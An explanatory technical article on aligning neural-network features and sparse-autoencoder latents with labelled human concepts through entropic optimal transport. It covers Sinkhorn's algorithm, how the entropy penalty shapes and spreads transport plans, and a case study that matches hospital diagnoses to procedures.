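# Aligning network features with human concepts by entropic optimal transport, and how to read ambiguous matches

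## What are features, concepts and transport plans?

Interpretability researchers try to explain what a trained neural network computes between input and answer. For each photograph or sentence, the network produces long lists of numbers, called activations, and researchers look for the parts of those lists that correspond to things people can name, such as a red wing or a word that starts with S. Optimal transport is an older field of mathematics that studies the most efficient way to move mass from one arrangement to another. Gaspard Monge studied the problem in 1781, and Leonid Kantorovich gave it its usual modern form in 1942. A solution is a table, called a transport plan, that shows how much of the weight of each item in one set goes to each item in a second set.

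Such a table could connect a network to a human vocabulary, with a row for each quantity inside the network and a column for each named property. Researchers have already used entropic optimal transport, a version with a penalty that spreads each item's weight across several matches, to link diagnoses to procedures in hospital records. No published study appears to have applied it to a network's whole set of features and a whole list of human concepts, so the case for this use rests on the mathematics and on experiments with related methods.

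### Neurons and learned features

A feature is a quantity inside a network that researchers interpret as a single unit. Neurons, which are individual positions in a list of activations, often make poor units because they can be polysemantic, meaning that they respond to several unrelated things. Anthropic's *Decomposing language models into understandable components* describes one neuron in a small language model that is active for academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. A neuron in a well-known vision model responds to both cat faces and the fronts of cars.

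The best-known explanation for polysemantic neurons is superposition, the idea that a network represents more features than it has neurons by letting features share them. *Finding Neurons in a Haystack* (2023) gives the toy example of a model with 100 neurons, each representing one feature of Python code and one of romance novels. The sharing does little harm as long as the two kinds of text rarely occur together. According to *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022), the discovery of polysemantic neurons led to the superposition hypothesis.

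Neurons can be polysemantic for other reasons. A feature may correspond to a direction in the space of activations, meaning a particular mixture of neurons, and *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) points out that these directions need not line up with individual neurons. When they don't, one neuron can pick up part of several features, even in a layer with room for all of them. Neurons can also become polysemantic by chance. In their survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, Shi, Li and colleagues (2026) describe work in which random starting weights placed several features on the same neuron and training left them there. They add that nobody has measured how much each cause contributes in a trained network.

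If features are mixtures of neurons, one can try to learn the mixtures with a small second network called a sparse autoencoder (SAE). *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (2023) describes training an SAE to reconstruct activations sampled from the model under study. The SAE maps an activation vector x to a second vector z = σ(W₁x + b₁), where σ typically sets negative values to zero, and then computes a reconstruction x̂ = W₂z + b₂. Training minimises the reconstruction error plus a penalty on activity in z. The vector z is usually much longer than x, but only a few of its entries are nonzero on any one input. Each entry is called a latent and counts as one feature. Anthropic's *Towards Monosemanticity* (2023) decomposed a layer of 512 neurons into more than 4,000 features.

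Latents are often easier to name than neurons, but there is no natural scale for how broad a concept each one covers. Feature splitting occurs when one human concept is divided among several latents. In *A is for Absorption*, Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) looked for latents that track the first letter of a word in the language model Gemma-2-2B. For the letter L they found two, one active on text fragments that start with a lower-case "l" and the other on those that start with a capital "L".

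A split of this kind may or may not reflect a distinction that the model makes. Shi and colleagues describe an experiment by Makelov and colleagues on artificial data drawn from two clusters. Over a wide range of penalty strengths, a randomly built dictionary of 1,000 latents scored better on reconstruction and sparsity combined than the best dictionary of two latents. The training objective can therefore favor splitting features even when the data contain no finer distinctions.

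Feature absorption is a less visible problem. It occurs when a latent for a general concept fails to activate on some instances of that concept because a more specific latent represents the concept there instead. Chanin and colleagues give the example of a latent for "starts with S". It is a fairly good detector, with an F1 score of 0.81 (F1 combines the share of detections that are correct with the share of true cases detected, and 1 is perfect), but it does not activate on the word "short". A latent for the word "short" activates instead, and its direction contains a component for "starts with S". When the researchers switched that latent off, the model's preference for the correct first letter fell sharply. This effect disappeared if they first removed the S component from the latent.

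The sparsity penalty causes absorption. The word "short" always starts with S, so representing "short" and "starts with S" separately takes two active latents, while a merged latent gives the same reconstruction with one. Chanin and colleagues reproduced this with four artificial features and four latents. When the features occurred independently, the SAE recovered all four. When one feature occurred only alongside another, the latent for the broader feature stopped activating whenever the narrower one was present. They also found absorption in every language-model SAE they tested.

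Some properties may not fit a single latent. The survey by Shi and colleagues cites studies in which language models represent the days of the week as points on a circle in activation space. An SAE can cover such a curve with many latents, each active on one part of it.

### Labelled concepts

The other side of the table lists concepts, which are properties that people have named and labelled in a dataset. A standard example is CUB-200-2011, a collection of nearly 12,000 photographs of 200 bird species, with labels for 312 attributes such as "striped breast" or "red wing". Each attribute is a row of zeros and ones, one per photograph. A feature also has one value per photograph, so the two can be compared directly. *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations* (Klotz, Dantas and colleagues, 2026) compares SAE latents with bird attributes this way.

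The alternative is to write a description based on the inputs that most activate a feature, which is risky. In a study by Bolukbasi and colleagues, summarised by Shi and colleagues, annotators found a pattern in 80% of the sets of top-activating sentences for neurons in the language model BERT. They also found one in 82% of the sets for random directions, but in only 14% of random sets of sentences. Fixing the vocabulary in advance at least prevents the description from being tailored to the examples.

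Fixed vocabularies have defects of their own:

- **Overlap.** A bird with a white belly will usually also count as having white underparts, so a feature that fits one label will tend to fit the other.
- **Nesting.** If a list contains both "sparrow" and "bird", every image with the first label should carry the second. This is the same relation that produces absorption in SAEs.
- **Omissions.** The CUB attributes describe the bird's body and leave out the water or branches behind it. A feature that responds to open water has no concept of its own in the list, yet its activity would probably rise and fall with "duck-like shape". Klotz and colleagues warn about exactly this kind of background cue.

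### Why a one-to-one list is too rigid

The simplest way to match features to concepts is to pick the best feature for each concept. Klotz and colleagues explain why this fails for the attribute "striped belly". An SAE may represent it with one latent for stripes and another for the belly region. Neither latent scores well alone, but together they capture the attribute. Their method can therefore match a concept to several latents.

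The same difficulty exists in the other direction. A latent for stripes in general belongs with "striped breast" as much as with "striped belly", and a polysemantic neuron may belong with several unrelated concepts. One-to-one matching is also impossible with 4,000 features and 312 attributes. Monge's version of the transport problem let several items send their mass to the same destination, but each item had to send all of its mass to one place. Kantorovich let each item split its mass among several destinations.

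### The table

A transport problem has three parts. The first is the cost matrix C, whose entry Cᵢⱼ measures how badly feature i fits concept j. The second is the weights, or marginals, which are the masses aᵢ and bⱼ assigned to each feature and each concept before matching. Each set of weights sums to 1. The third is the plan P, a table of non-negative numbers in which Pᵢⱼ is the mass that goes from feature i to concept j.

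Take three invented features and three bird attributes, with these costs (0 would be a perfect fit):

| Feature | Striped breast | Striped belly | Red wing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stripes | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.9 |
| Belly region | 0.8 | 0.3 | 0.9 |
| Red patches | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.1 |

Suppose the features have weights 0.5, 0.2 and 0.3, and the concepts 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3. The unregularised transport problem, the version without an entropy penalty, is to

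minimise Σᵢⱼ CᵢⱼPᵢⱼ, with Pᵢⱼ ≥ 0, Σⱼ Pᵢⱼ = aᵢ for every row and Σᵢ Pᵢⱼ = bⱼ for every column.

Peyré and Cuturi (2018), in *Computational Optimal Transport*, illustrate it with warehouses that hold fixed stocks and factories that need fixed deliveries, where C is the price of shipping one unit along each route. At least one valid table always exists, because the independent plan, with entries aᵢbⱼ, has the right sums. It ignores the costs, though, and in the example its total is about 0.54. The cheapest plan costs 0.19:

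| Feature | Striped breast | Striped belly | Red wing | Row sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stripes | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Belly region | 0 | 0.2 | 0 | 0.2 |
| Red patches | 0 | 0 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| Column sum | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 1 |

The stripes feature sends four times as much mass to "striped breast" as to "striped belly", although it fits both equally well. The imbalance comes entirely from the weights. The belly feature fills 0.2 of the 0.3 available under "striped belly", and the stripes feature supplies the remaining 0.1.

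### How many entries a plan needs

With n features and m concepts, there is always an optimal plan with at most n + m − 1 non-zero entries. Peyré (2025) proves this in *Optimal Transport for Machine Learners*. If an optimal plan has mass in all four corners of some rectangle in the table, we can add a small amount to two opposite corners and subtract it from the other two without changing the row and column sums. The total cost cannot fall, since the plan was optimal, and it cannot rise, because the reverse change would then lower it. We can therefore keep shifting mass at the same total cost until a corner reaches zero. The same move works on longer closed loops of cells, so some optimal plan has no loops. If we draw the rows and columns as n + m points and each non-zero entry as a line between two of them, this plan gives a drawing without loops, which can have at most n + m − 1 lines.

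Every feature with positive weight needs at least one non-zero entry, which leaves at most m − 1 extra entries in such a plan. With 4,000 features and 312 attributes, the plan splits at most 311 features and assigns each of the others to a single concept, however many concepts those features relate to. A row with one entry is therefore weak evidence that a feature has one meaning.

One-to-one assignment is the special case with n features, n concepts and a weight of 1/n on each. A plan without loops must have some row or column with only one non-zero entry. That entry has to carry the full 1/n, which uses up both its row and its column. Removing both and repeating the argument leaves each feature matched to exactly one concept. The transport problem then has the same minimum as a search over all one-to-one pairings. Checking every pairing would be infeasible, since Peyré and Cuturi note that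 70 items already allow more than 10¹⁰⁰ pairings.

In the bird example, with equal weights of one third, the transport plan pairs the stripes feature with "striped breast", the belly feature with "striped belly" and the red patches feature with "red wing". The costs have not changed, so the stripes feature still fits two concepts equally well, but its row in the plan no longer shows this.

### Equally cheap plans

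The optimal plan need not be unique. Peyré and Cuturi's smallest example has two blue points on opposite corners of a square and two red points on the other corners, so each blue point is equally far from both red ones. Both ways of pairing blue points with red ones are therefore optimal.

Changing one cell of the bird table has the same effect. With the original weights, if the second feature responds to the bird's whole underside, its cost for "striped breast" falls from 0.8 to 0.3. The minimum cost is still 0.19, but many plans now reach it. In one, the stripes feature sends 0.4 to "striped breast" and 0.1 to "striped belly", as before, and the underside feature goes entirely to "striped belly". In another, the stripes feature sends 0.2 to "striped breast" and 0.3 to "striped belly", and the underside feature goes entirely to "striped breast". Any blend of these two plans has the same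 cost, and which plan a researcher sees may depend on the software.

The stripes feature has had the same costs throughout, but its row has been split 0.4 to 0.1, split 0.2 to 0.3, and not split at all. What can we conclude about a feature when a plan divides its mass among several concepts?

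## How does the entropy penalty make a plan soft?

The way researchers compute a plan can split a row, whatever the costs are. With large tables, they often add an entropy term to the problem. Entropy measures how evenly a plan spreads its mass. The modified problem has exactly one best plan, in which every feature sends some mass to every concept.

### The entropic problem

The entropy of a plan is H(P) = −Σᵢⱼ Pᵢⱼ log Pᵢⱼ, with natural logarithms. It is zero when all the mass sits in one cell and grows as the mass spreads out. Among plans with the same row and column sums, the independent plan has the highest entropy. The entropic problem is to

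minimise Σᵢⱼ CᵢⱼPᵢⱼ − ε H(P),

over the same tables as before. The positive number ε is the penalty strength. Peyré and Cuturi define H with an extra term, but that term is constant when the total mass is 1, so the best plan is the same.

Lagrange's method for problems with constraints gives the shape of the solution. We attach a multiplier fᵢ to each row sum and gⱼ to each column sum, then set the derivative with respect to each entry to zero:

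Cᵢⱼ + ε log Pᵢⱼ + ε − fᵢ − gⱼ = 0.

Solving for Pᵢⱼ and collecting the terms that depend only on the row or only on the column gives

Pᵢⱼ = uᵢ exp(−Cᵢⱼ/ε) vⱼ,

with uᵢ = exp(fᵢ/ε − 1) and vⱼ = exp(gⱼ/ε). The costs enter only through the middle factor, which shrinks to about 37% of its value each time the cost rises by ε. The other two factors adjust the rows and columns to the required sums. With 4,000 features and 312 attributes, the plan has 1,248,000 entries but only 4,312 unknown factors.

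### Sinkhorn's algorithm

Sinkhorn's algorithm finds these factors by correcting the rows and the columns in turn:

1. Compute a table K with entries Kᵢⱼ = exp(−Cᵢⱼ/ε).
2. Set every vⱼ to 1.
3. For each row, set uᵢ = aᵢ / Σⱼ Kᵢⱼvⱼ. The rows of the table uᵢKᵢⱼvⱼ now have the right sums.
4. For each column, set vⱼ = bⱼ / Σᵢ Kᵢⱼuᵢ. The columns now have the right sums, but the row sums have usually moved.
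5. Add up the gaps between the row sums and the weights aᵢ. If the total is above a chosen tolerance, such as 10⁻⁶, return to step 3.
6. Output Pᵢⱼ = uᵢKᵢⱼvⱼ.

Take the first bird table from the previous section, with ε = 0.1. The first pass through step 3 sends 0.25 of the stripes feature's mass to "striped breast" and 0.25 to "striped belly", as its equal costs would suggest. The three columns then add up to 0.251, 0.448 and 0.301, when they should hold 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3. Step 4 therefore multiplies the first column by 1.59 and the second by 0.67. This leaves row sums of 0.565, 0.135 and 0.300 in place of 0.5, 0.2 and 0.3. After a second pass they are 0.525, 0.175 and 0.299, and the process ends at this plan:

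| Feature | Striped breast | Striped belly | Red wing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stripes | 0.395 | 0.105 | 0.0001 |
| Belly region | 0.005 | 0.195 | 0.0004 |
| Red patches | 0.0004 | 0.0001 | 0.2995 |

This plan has a transport cost of about 0.193, compared with the minimum of 0.19. The stripes feature is no longer split evenly, because the column corrections adjusted the plan to match the concept weights.

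The algorithm always converges, and the error shrinks at least geometrically. Peyré and Cuturi warn that convergence slows as ε falls. In the worst cases, where the cost table looks close to random, the number of passes can grow exponentially with 1/ε.

Some users stop the run early. *Sinkhorn Distances* (Cuturi, 2013) used a fixed 20 passes to classify handwritten digits, and in its speed tests stopped once no transport cost changed by more than 0.01% between passes. Such rules suit someone who needs only the total cost. Anyone reading individual entries should also check the row sums, since the entries from an unfinished run do not add up to the weights.

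A final repair can restore the row and column sums. In *Near-linear time approximation algorithms for optimal transport via Sinkhorn iteration* (2017), Altschuler and colleagues scale down every row and column that holds too much mass. They then distribute the missing mass in proportion to the row and column shortfalls, as an independent plan would. If the run stopped far too early, a visible part of the plan may therefore come from the repair rather than the costs. Using this repair, they proved that for a fixed accuracy the running time is nearly proportional to the number of cells in the cost table.

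### Why small penalties need logarithms

When ε is small, the entries of K can be too small for a computer to store. Double-precision arithmetic rounds exp(−x) to zero once x passes about 745, and single precision, which is common on graphics processors, does so at roughly 100. The smallest cost in the belly row of the bird table is 0.3, so in single precision that whole row of K becomes zero when ε falls below about 0.003, and step 3 divides by zero.

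The remedy is to store logarithms of the factors. If we now write fᵢ = ε log uᵢ and gⱼ = ε log vⱼ, which moves the constant −1 into fᵢ, step 3 becomes

fᵢ = ε log aᵢ − ε log Σⱼ exp((gⱼ − Cᵢⱼ)/ε).

The exponentials could still vanish, so the program first finds the smallest value of Cᵢⱼ − gⱼ in the row, which we can call mᵢ, and takes it outside the sum:

fᵢ = ε log aᵢ + mᵢ − ε log Σⱼ exp(−(Cᵢⱼ − gⱼ − mᵢ)/ε).

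The largest term in the sum is now exp(0) = 1, so the sum cannot be zero. Any term that still rounds to zero is negligible by comparison. Step 4 changes in the same way. The logarithmic version gives the same plan, but Peyré and Cuturi note that it is slower because every step computes a new exponential for each cell.

### One plan, with no empty cells

The entropic problem has only one optimal plan for given costs, weights and ε, so the plan doesn't depend on the software or starting values. Suppose two different plans both reached the minimum. Their average would have the right row and column sums, and its transport cost would be the average of their costs. Its entropy would be higher than the average of their entropies, because −x log x is strictly concave. The average would then have a lower objective value than the minimum, which is impossible. The factors uᵢ and vⱼ are not unique, because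 doubling every uᵢ and halving every vⱼ gives the same plan.

The formula also shows that every entry is positive when the costs are finite and the weights are positive, since each entry is a product of three positive numbers. Moving a tiny mass δ into an empty cell raises the transport cost by at most a fixed multiple of δ, but it lowers the entropy term by about ε δ log(1/δ), which is larger once δ is small enough. Adding a small enough mass to an empty cell therefore always lowers the objective, however poor the match.

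A non-zero entry in an entropic plan is therefore no evidence that a feature matches a concept. In a large table, an optimal plan without the entropy penalty can leave nearly all the cells empty, while the entropic plan fills every one. Charts of entropic plans often look sparse only because their makers have hidden small entries. Peyré and Cuturi, for example, draw lines only for entries above a small threshold.

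The plan has no zeros because the penalty is entropy. Peyré and Cuturi describe another penalty, on the sum of the squared entries, that also makes the plan unique but leaves cells empty. Its algorithm is slower and harder to run on many problems at once.

### From the cheapest plan to the independent one

As ε grows, −Cᵢⱼ/ε approaches zero and every entry of K approaches 1. The formula then reduces to Pᵢⱼ = uᵢvⱼ, and the only table of that form with the required row and column sums is the independent plan, aᵢbⱼ. Peyré bounds how far the entropic plan can be from the independent plan using mutual information, which measures how much knowing the row reduces uncertainty about the column. Mutual information equals −H(P) up to a constant and is zero only for the independent plan. If no cost is negative, the mutual information of the entropic plan is at most the largest cost divided by ε.

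With ε = 1 the bird plan is already close to this limit. The numbers in brackets are the entries of the independent plan:

| Feature | Striped breast | Striped belly | Red wing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stripes | 0.24 (0.20) | 0.16 (0.15) | 0.10 (0.15) |
| Belly region | 0.07 (0.08) | 0.08 (0.06) | 0.05 (0.06) |
| Red patches | 0.09 (0.12) | 0.06 (0.09) | 0.15 (0.09) |

The red patches feature sends 0.09 to "striped breast", a concept it fits very badly. That is more than the belly feature sends to "striped belly", its best match, because red patches has more mass to send and "striped breast" can receive the most. Compared with the independent plan, the first entry is lower and the second is higher, which agrees with the costs.

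Peyré also derives how the costs first show up when ε is large. To a first approximation,

Pᵢⱼ ≈ aᵢbⱼ (1 − C̃ᵢⱼ/ε),

where C̃ᵢⱼ is the cost minus its row average and its column average, plus the overall average, with all averages weighted by a and b. For the stripes feature and "striped breast", C̃ is about −0.20. The approximation at ε = 1 is then 0.240, and the exact entry is 0.242. A feature that fits every concept equally badly has the same row as one that fits every concept equally well, because subtracting the row average removes the difference.

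For the opposite limit, let P\* be any of the cheapest plans and Pε the entropic plan. Since Pε minimises the entropic problem, its total there cannot exceed the total for P\*. Rearranging that inequality gives

0 ≤ cost(Pε) − cost(P\*) ≤ ε (H(Pε) − H(P\*)).

Entropy is bounded, so the difference in cost goes to zero as ε does. The inequality also implies that Pε has at least as much entropy as every minimum-cost plan. The limit is therefore the most spread-out minimum-cost plan. In Cuturi's digit experiment, halving ε from a small value reduced the median excess over the minimum cost from 3.4% to 1.2%.

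In the original bird table only one plan is cheapest, so the entropic plan approaches it. The table with the underside feature had many cheapest plans. There the limit is:

| Feature | Striped breast | Striped belly | Red wing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stripes | 0.286 | 0.214 | 0 |
| Underside | 0.114 | 0.086 | 0 |
| Red patches | 0 | 0 | 0.3 |

The first two features both divide their mass 4 to 3, the ratio of the weights of the two striped concepts. A tie in the costs can therefore keep a row split however small ε becomes, but the weights determine the proportions.

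### The scale of the costs

Dividing the entropic objective by ε gives Σᵢⱼ (Cᵢⱼ/ε)Pᵢⱼ − H(P), so the plan that minimises it depends on the costs and ε only through the ratio C/ε. If costs between 0 and 1 are rewritten as percentages and ε stays at 0.1, the penalty becomes a hundred times weaker relative to the costs. A reported value of ε therefore can't be interpreted without the scale of the costs.

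Cuturi dealt with this by choosing ε relative to the median cost. The values tried for digit classification were the median divided by 5, 7, 9 and 11, and dividing by 9 worked best most often. The median cost in the bird table is 0.8, so this rule would give ε ≈ 0.09. The rule makes experiments easier to compare, but there is no particular reason to expect a value that worked for pixels in digit images to work for features and concepts.

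A case with two features and two concepts shows the dependence exactly. Give all four a weight of ½, and let p be the share of its mass that feature 1 sends to concept 1. The row and column sums then force feature 2 to send the same share to concept 2. The diagonal entries of the plan are p/2 and the other two are (1 − p)/2. If we multiply the diagonal entries together and divide by the product of the other two, all the factors u and v cancel, which leaves

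(p/(1 − p))² = exp(D/ε), with D = C₁₂ + C₂₁ − C₁₁ − C₂₂.

Taking square roots and solving for p gives

p = 1/(1 + exp(−D/(2ε))).

D is the extra cost of pairing each feature with the other's concept. For the stripes and belly features and the two striped concepts in the original table, D = 0.2 + 0.8 − 0.2 − 0.3 = 0.5. The share is 0.92 with ε = 0.1 and 0.56 with ε = 1. Doubling all the costs raises D to 1. If ε doubles too, from 0.1 to 0.2, the exponent stays at −2.5 and the share stays at 0.92. If ε stays at 0.1, the share rises to 0.99, although nothing about the features has changed.

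The stripes feature sends 92% of its mass to "striped breast" in this example even though it fits both concepts equally well. The belly feature fits "striped breast" poorly, so it supplies most of the mass that "striped belly" can receive, and most of the stripes feature's mass has to go to "striped breast". If the belly feature also fitted both concepts equally well, D would be zero and both features would split their mass evenly at every value of ε. How small ε has to be before the penalty stops mattering therefore depends on differences between costs across the table.

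### Two reasons to want a soft plan

Transport researchers first used the penalty to describe how people travel. Planners had found that real traffic is more spread out than the lowest-cost plan, which concentrates trips on a few routes. Their "gravity" models, named by analogy with Newton's law, predicted more trips between large places and fewer between distant ones. According to the publisher's summary of Alan Wilson's book *Entropy in Urban and Regional Modelling* (1970), Wilson realised in 1966 that the gravity model also follows from an analogy with statistical mechanics. Many different sets of individual journeys can produce the same table of trips, and the table that can arise in the most ways has the highest entropy. Wilson published the traffic model in 1969. Here a soft plan is a prediction that planners can compare with counts of actual journeys.

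Cuturi's first reason for adding the penalty was speed. The running time of exact methods grew at least as fast as d³ log d for two histograms with d bins each, and comparing histograms with a few hundred bins could take more than a few seconds. Sinkhorn's algorithm needs only multiplications of a table by a vector, which graphics processors do quickly, and Cuturi measured speedups of several orders of magnitude. Peyré and Cuturi trace the algorithm's steps to Yule in 1912 and Kruithof in 1937, and credit Sinkhorn with proving in 1964 that they converge.

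Cuturi also argued that the plans with the lowest transport cost are outliers among all possible plans. The first version of his paper went further and called them "extremely unlikely to appear in nature". On the digits, classification was also better with entropic transport costs than with exact ones. But *Massively scalable Sinkhorn distances via the Nyström method* (2018) describes the penalty's original appeal as purely computational, with interest in its statistical properties coming later.

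The two reasons imply different readings of the same row. If the penalty is there for speed, the real target is the optimal plan without the penalty, and any spreading that disappears at smaller ε is approximation error. In Wilson's approach, the spreading is part of the claim, so the value of ε has to be justified with data, but a researcher aligning features with concepts has no equivalent of traffic counts to fit it to.

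## How were transport plans used to link diagnoses to procedures?

Hospital billing records pose a matching problem much like the one between features and concepts. The record of an admission lists the patient's diagnoses and procedures, but not which procedure treated which diagnosis. In *Interpretable ICD Code Embeddings with Self- and Mutual-Attention Mechanisms*, Luo, Xu and Carin (2019) used transport plans to estimate the missing links. Diagnoses take the place of features in these plans, and procedures take the place of concepts.

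### The admission records

The data came from MIMIC-III, a public database of more than 58,000 hospital admissions between 2001 and 2012. Each admission has 1 to 41 diagnosis codes and 1 to 40 procedure codes from the International Classification of Diseases (ICD). The codes are ordered by a manually defined billing priority, so their order gives little information about clinical relationships. One diagnosis can also lead to several procedures, and several diagnoses can share one procedure.

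Luo and colleagues made three subsets by leaving out codes that appeared too rarely:

| Subset | Admissions | Diagnoses | Procedures | Minimum appearances per code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 28,315 | 247 | 75 | 500 |
| Medium | 30,555 | 874 | 258 | 100 |
| Large | 31,213 | 2,765 | 819 | 10 |

The model builds a separate transport problem for each admission, so a typical table has only a few rows and columns.

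### Costs, weights and training

Every code has an embedding, a list of 200 numbers that starts out random and changes during training. If u is the embedding of a diagnosis and v that of a procedure, the cost of pairing them is

C = 1 − (u · v) / (‖u‖ ‖v‖).

The fraction is the cosine of the angle between the two embeddings, so the cost is 0 when they point the same way, 1 when they are perpendicular and 2 when they are opposite.

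A small self-attention network takes the embeddings of all the diagnoses in an admission and gives each diagnosis a positive weight, with the weights summing to 1. The procedures share the mass equally, so in an admission with five procedures each must receive 0.2. A diagnosis with a weight of 0.5 must therefore send mass to at least three procedures, whatever the transport costs.

The diagnosis weights have a second use. The model takes the weighted average of the diagnosis embeddings and compares it with the embedding of each procedure, which gives a probability that the procedure belongs to the admission. A prediction loss rewards high probabilities for the recorded procedures and low ones for an equal number of randomly chosen procedures that are absent from the record. For each admission, the full training objective is

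prediction loss + 0.1 × (lowest transport cost between diagnoses and procedures).

Training alternates between two steps. The program first finds the best plan for each admission in a batch, using the current embeddings and weights. It then holds those plans fixed and adjusts the embeddings and the attention network to lower the objective.

The transport term is fairly weak. With a factor of 0.1 and no cost above 2, it can add at most 0.2 to the loss per admission, whereas a model that gave every procedure a probability of one half would have a prediction loss of about 5.5 on an admission with four procedures. Raising the factor to 1 barely changed the results, but at 10 the transport term dominated and the recommendations got worse.

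While the plans are fixed, the transport term depends only on the embeddings, so only the prediction loss trains the attention network's parameters. A diagnosis therefore gets a large weight when it helps to predict procedures. Luo and colleagues read the weights as a sign of how serious each disease is, and in one of their examples cardiac arrest gets the largest weight. But a serious disease that rarely changes the list of procedures could get a small weight.

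### Proximal steps and the vanishing penalty

It is natural to call these plans entropic, because the program computes them with Sinkhorn's algorithm. However, the training objective contains the ordinary transport cost with no entropy term. The program approaches the cheapest plan through a series of proximal steps, a method that Xie, Wang and colleagues (2018), in *A Fast Proximal Point Method for Computing Exact Wasserstein Distance*, developed for exact transport. Each step penalises distance from the previous plan. Step k finds the plan P⁽ᵏ⁾ that minimises

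Σᵢⱼ CᵢⱼPᵢⱼ + β Σᵢⱼ Pᵢⱼ log(Pᵢⱼ / Pᵢⱼ⁽ᵏ⁻¹⁾),

with the usual row and column sums. Luo and colleagues set β to 0.5 and started from the independent plan aᵢbⱼ.

Lagrange's method gives the form of each new plan, just as it did for the entropic problem:

Pᵢⱼ⁽ᵏ⁾ = uᵢ Pᵢⱼ⁽ᵏ⁻¹⁾ exp(−Cᵢⱼ/β) vⱼ.

Sinkhorn's algorithm finds the row factors uᵢ and column factors vⱼ for that step in an inner loop. Every step multiplies the old plan by exp(−Cᵢⱼ/β) once more. After k steps we can collect all the row factors, including aᵢ, into one factor Uᵢ, and all the column factors into Vⱼ:

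Pᵢⱼ⁽ᵏ⁾ = Uᵢ exp(−kCᵢⱼ/β) Vⱼ.

This is the form of an entropic plan with ε = β/k. If each inner loop has converged, the table also has the right row and column sums. The entropic problem is convex, so any table with this form and these sums is its unique solution. Therefore k proximal steps from the independent plan give exactly this entropic plan.

The two-by-two example from the previous section shows how quickly the penalty fades. With β = 0.5, the stripes feature sends these shares of its mass to "striped breast":

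| Steps | Equivalent ε | Share sent to "striped breast" |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.62 |
| 2 | 0.25 | 0.73 |
| 5 | 0.1 | 0.92 |
| 10 | 0.05 | 0.993 |

As the number of steps grows, ε goes to zero and the plan approaches the most spread-out minimum-cost plan, as before. A fully converged plan therefore has no entropic smoothing, and any row that is still split is split because of the weights or tied costs. In the example, the converged share is 1, but someone who mistook β for ε would expect 0.62.

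The published algorithm runs until convergence but gives no tolerance, so readers can't work out a particular plan's equivalent ε from the paper. Stopping after 50 steps would give an equivalent ε of 0.01.

Peyré and Cuturi describe the same link between proximal steps and a shrinking penalty. Xie and colleagues state it as an approximation, because their version usually makes only one Sinkhorn pass per step. The plan still has the form above, but its row and column sums can differ slightly from the required values.

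The method also avoids the problem of numbers too small to store. The program never computes exp(−kC/β) by itself, because the stored plan already contains the accumulated product along with its scaling factors. In a test on two one-dimensional distributions, Xie and colleagues found that ordinary Sinkhorn gave a blurred plan at ε = 0.01 and had not converged after 2,000 passes at ε = 0.0001. Proximal steps reached the sparse optimal plan, and changing β from 0.1 to 0.001 made little visible difference. They point out that a user who wants a smooth plan can stop early, so that the number of steps controls the smoothness as ε does in ordinary Sinkhorn.

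### Did transport improve the recommendations?

Luo and colleagues trained the model on 80% of the admissions and tested it by having it recommend procedures for the rest. Top-1 recall is the share of an admission's recorded procedures that the highest-ranked recommendation recovers, averaged over admissions. It is low even for a good model because one recommendation cannot recover several procedures. On the small subset, the full model's first recommendation was correct in 59.7% of admissions, but its top-1 recall was 24.8%.

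To see which parts of the model mattered, they replaced self-attention with max-pooling, which keeps the largest value at each position of the diagnosis embeddings, and trained both versions with and without the transport term. The table gives top-1 recall in per cent:

| Version | Small | Medium | Large |
|---|---|---|---|
| Max-pooling, no transport | 24.5 | 10.1 | 7.4 |
| Self-attention, no transport | 24.4 | 18.2 | 8.0 |
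| Max-pooling, transport | 23.7 | 12.4 | 6.9 |
| Self-attention, transport (full model) | 24.8 | 20.3 | 8.5 |

With self-attention, the transport term raised recall by 0.4 points on the small subset, 2.1 on the medium one and 0.5 on the large one. With max-pooling, it raised recall on the medium subset but lowered it on the other two. The pattern is similar for lists of ten recommendations, where the term raised the self-attention model's recall from 73.6% to 74.9% on the small subset, from 66.0% to 68.9% on the medium one and from 56.6% to 60.0% on the large one.

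The diagnosis weights might explain why transport needed self-attention. Luo and colleagues do not say which weights the max-pooling version used for transport. If the weights were equal, the plan had to match every minor diagnosis as strongly as the main one, and training then pulled the embeddings of minor diagnoses towards unrelated procedures.

The largest gain in the table, from self-attention on the medium subset, is a little odd. The max-pooling model without transport recovered 10.1% of procedures with one recommendation but 38.0% with three, so it must often have ranked a correct procedure second or third. With three recommendations, it recovered slightly more than the 36.6% recovered by self-attention alone.

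Luo and colleagues report that 90% confidence intervals were narrower than ±0.15 points. Within each subset, every difference in the table is larger than 0.15 points, except the 0.1-point difference between the two versions without transport on the small subset. But each figure is an average over models that shared one test set and most of their training data, so the intervals probably understate how much the results would vary with other patients.

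The strongest outside baseline was Bayesian personalised ranking, a standard recommendation method, with a top-1 recall of 23.5%, 10.2% and 7.3% on the three subsets. Word2Vec, which learns embeddings from codes that occur together, reached 19.5%, 7.8% and 5.3%. Both did better on the small subset than the method of *Gromov-Wasserstein Learning for Graph Matching and Node Embedding* (2019), which uses distances within each set of codes and reached 13.1%. The full model came first on every measure except how often its first recommendation was correct on the large subset (27.9%, against 28.2% for the version without transport).

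These scores do not test the plans, because the model uses transport only during training and ranks recommended procedures by predicted probability. The transport term could improve the embeddings overall even if many individual links in the plans were wrong.

### Are the links clinically correct?

Luo and colleagues rely on examples to support the links, showing plans for a few admissions in the main text and six more in an appendix. The plans move the mass of end-stage renal disease to haemodialysis and that of cardiac arrest to cardiopulmonary resuscitation. In other admissions, they link respiratory failure to mechanical ventilation and pulmonary insufficiency to the insertion of a breathing tube. These pairings make obvious medical sense. But Luo and colleagues chose the examples, and they report no scoring by clinicians and no count of correct links in a random sample of admissions.

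The plans in the figures also differ from those used in training. The columns in the figures are the five procedures that the model recommends, whether or not they are in the patient's record. On the small subset, 36.3% of the top five recommendations were in the record, so on average fewer than two of the five columns would be procedures the patient had. The model recommends a procedure because its embedding is close to those of the heavily weighted diagnoses, and the plan favors pairing them for the same reason.

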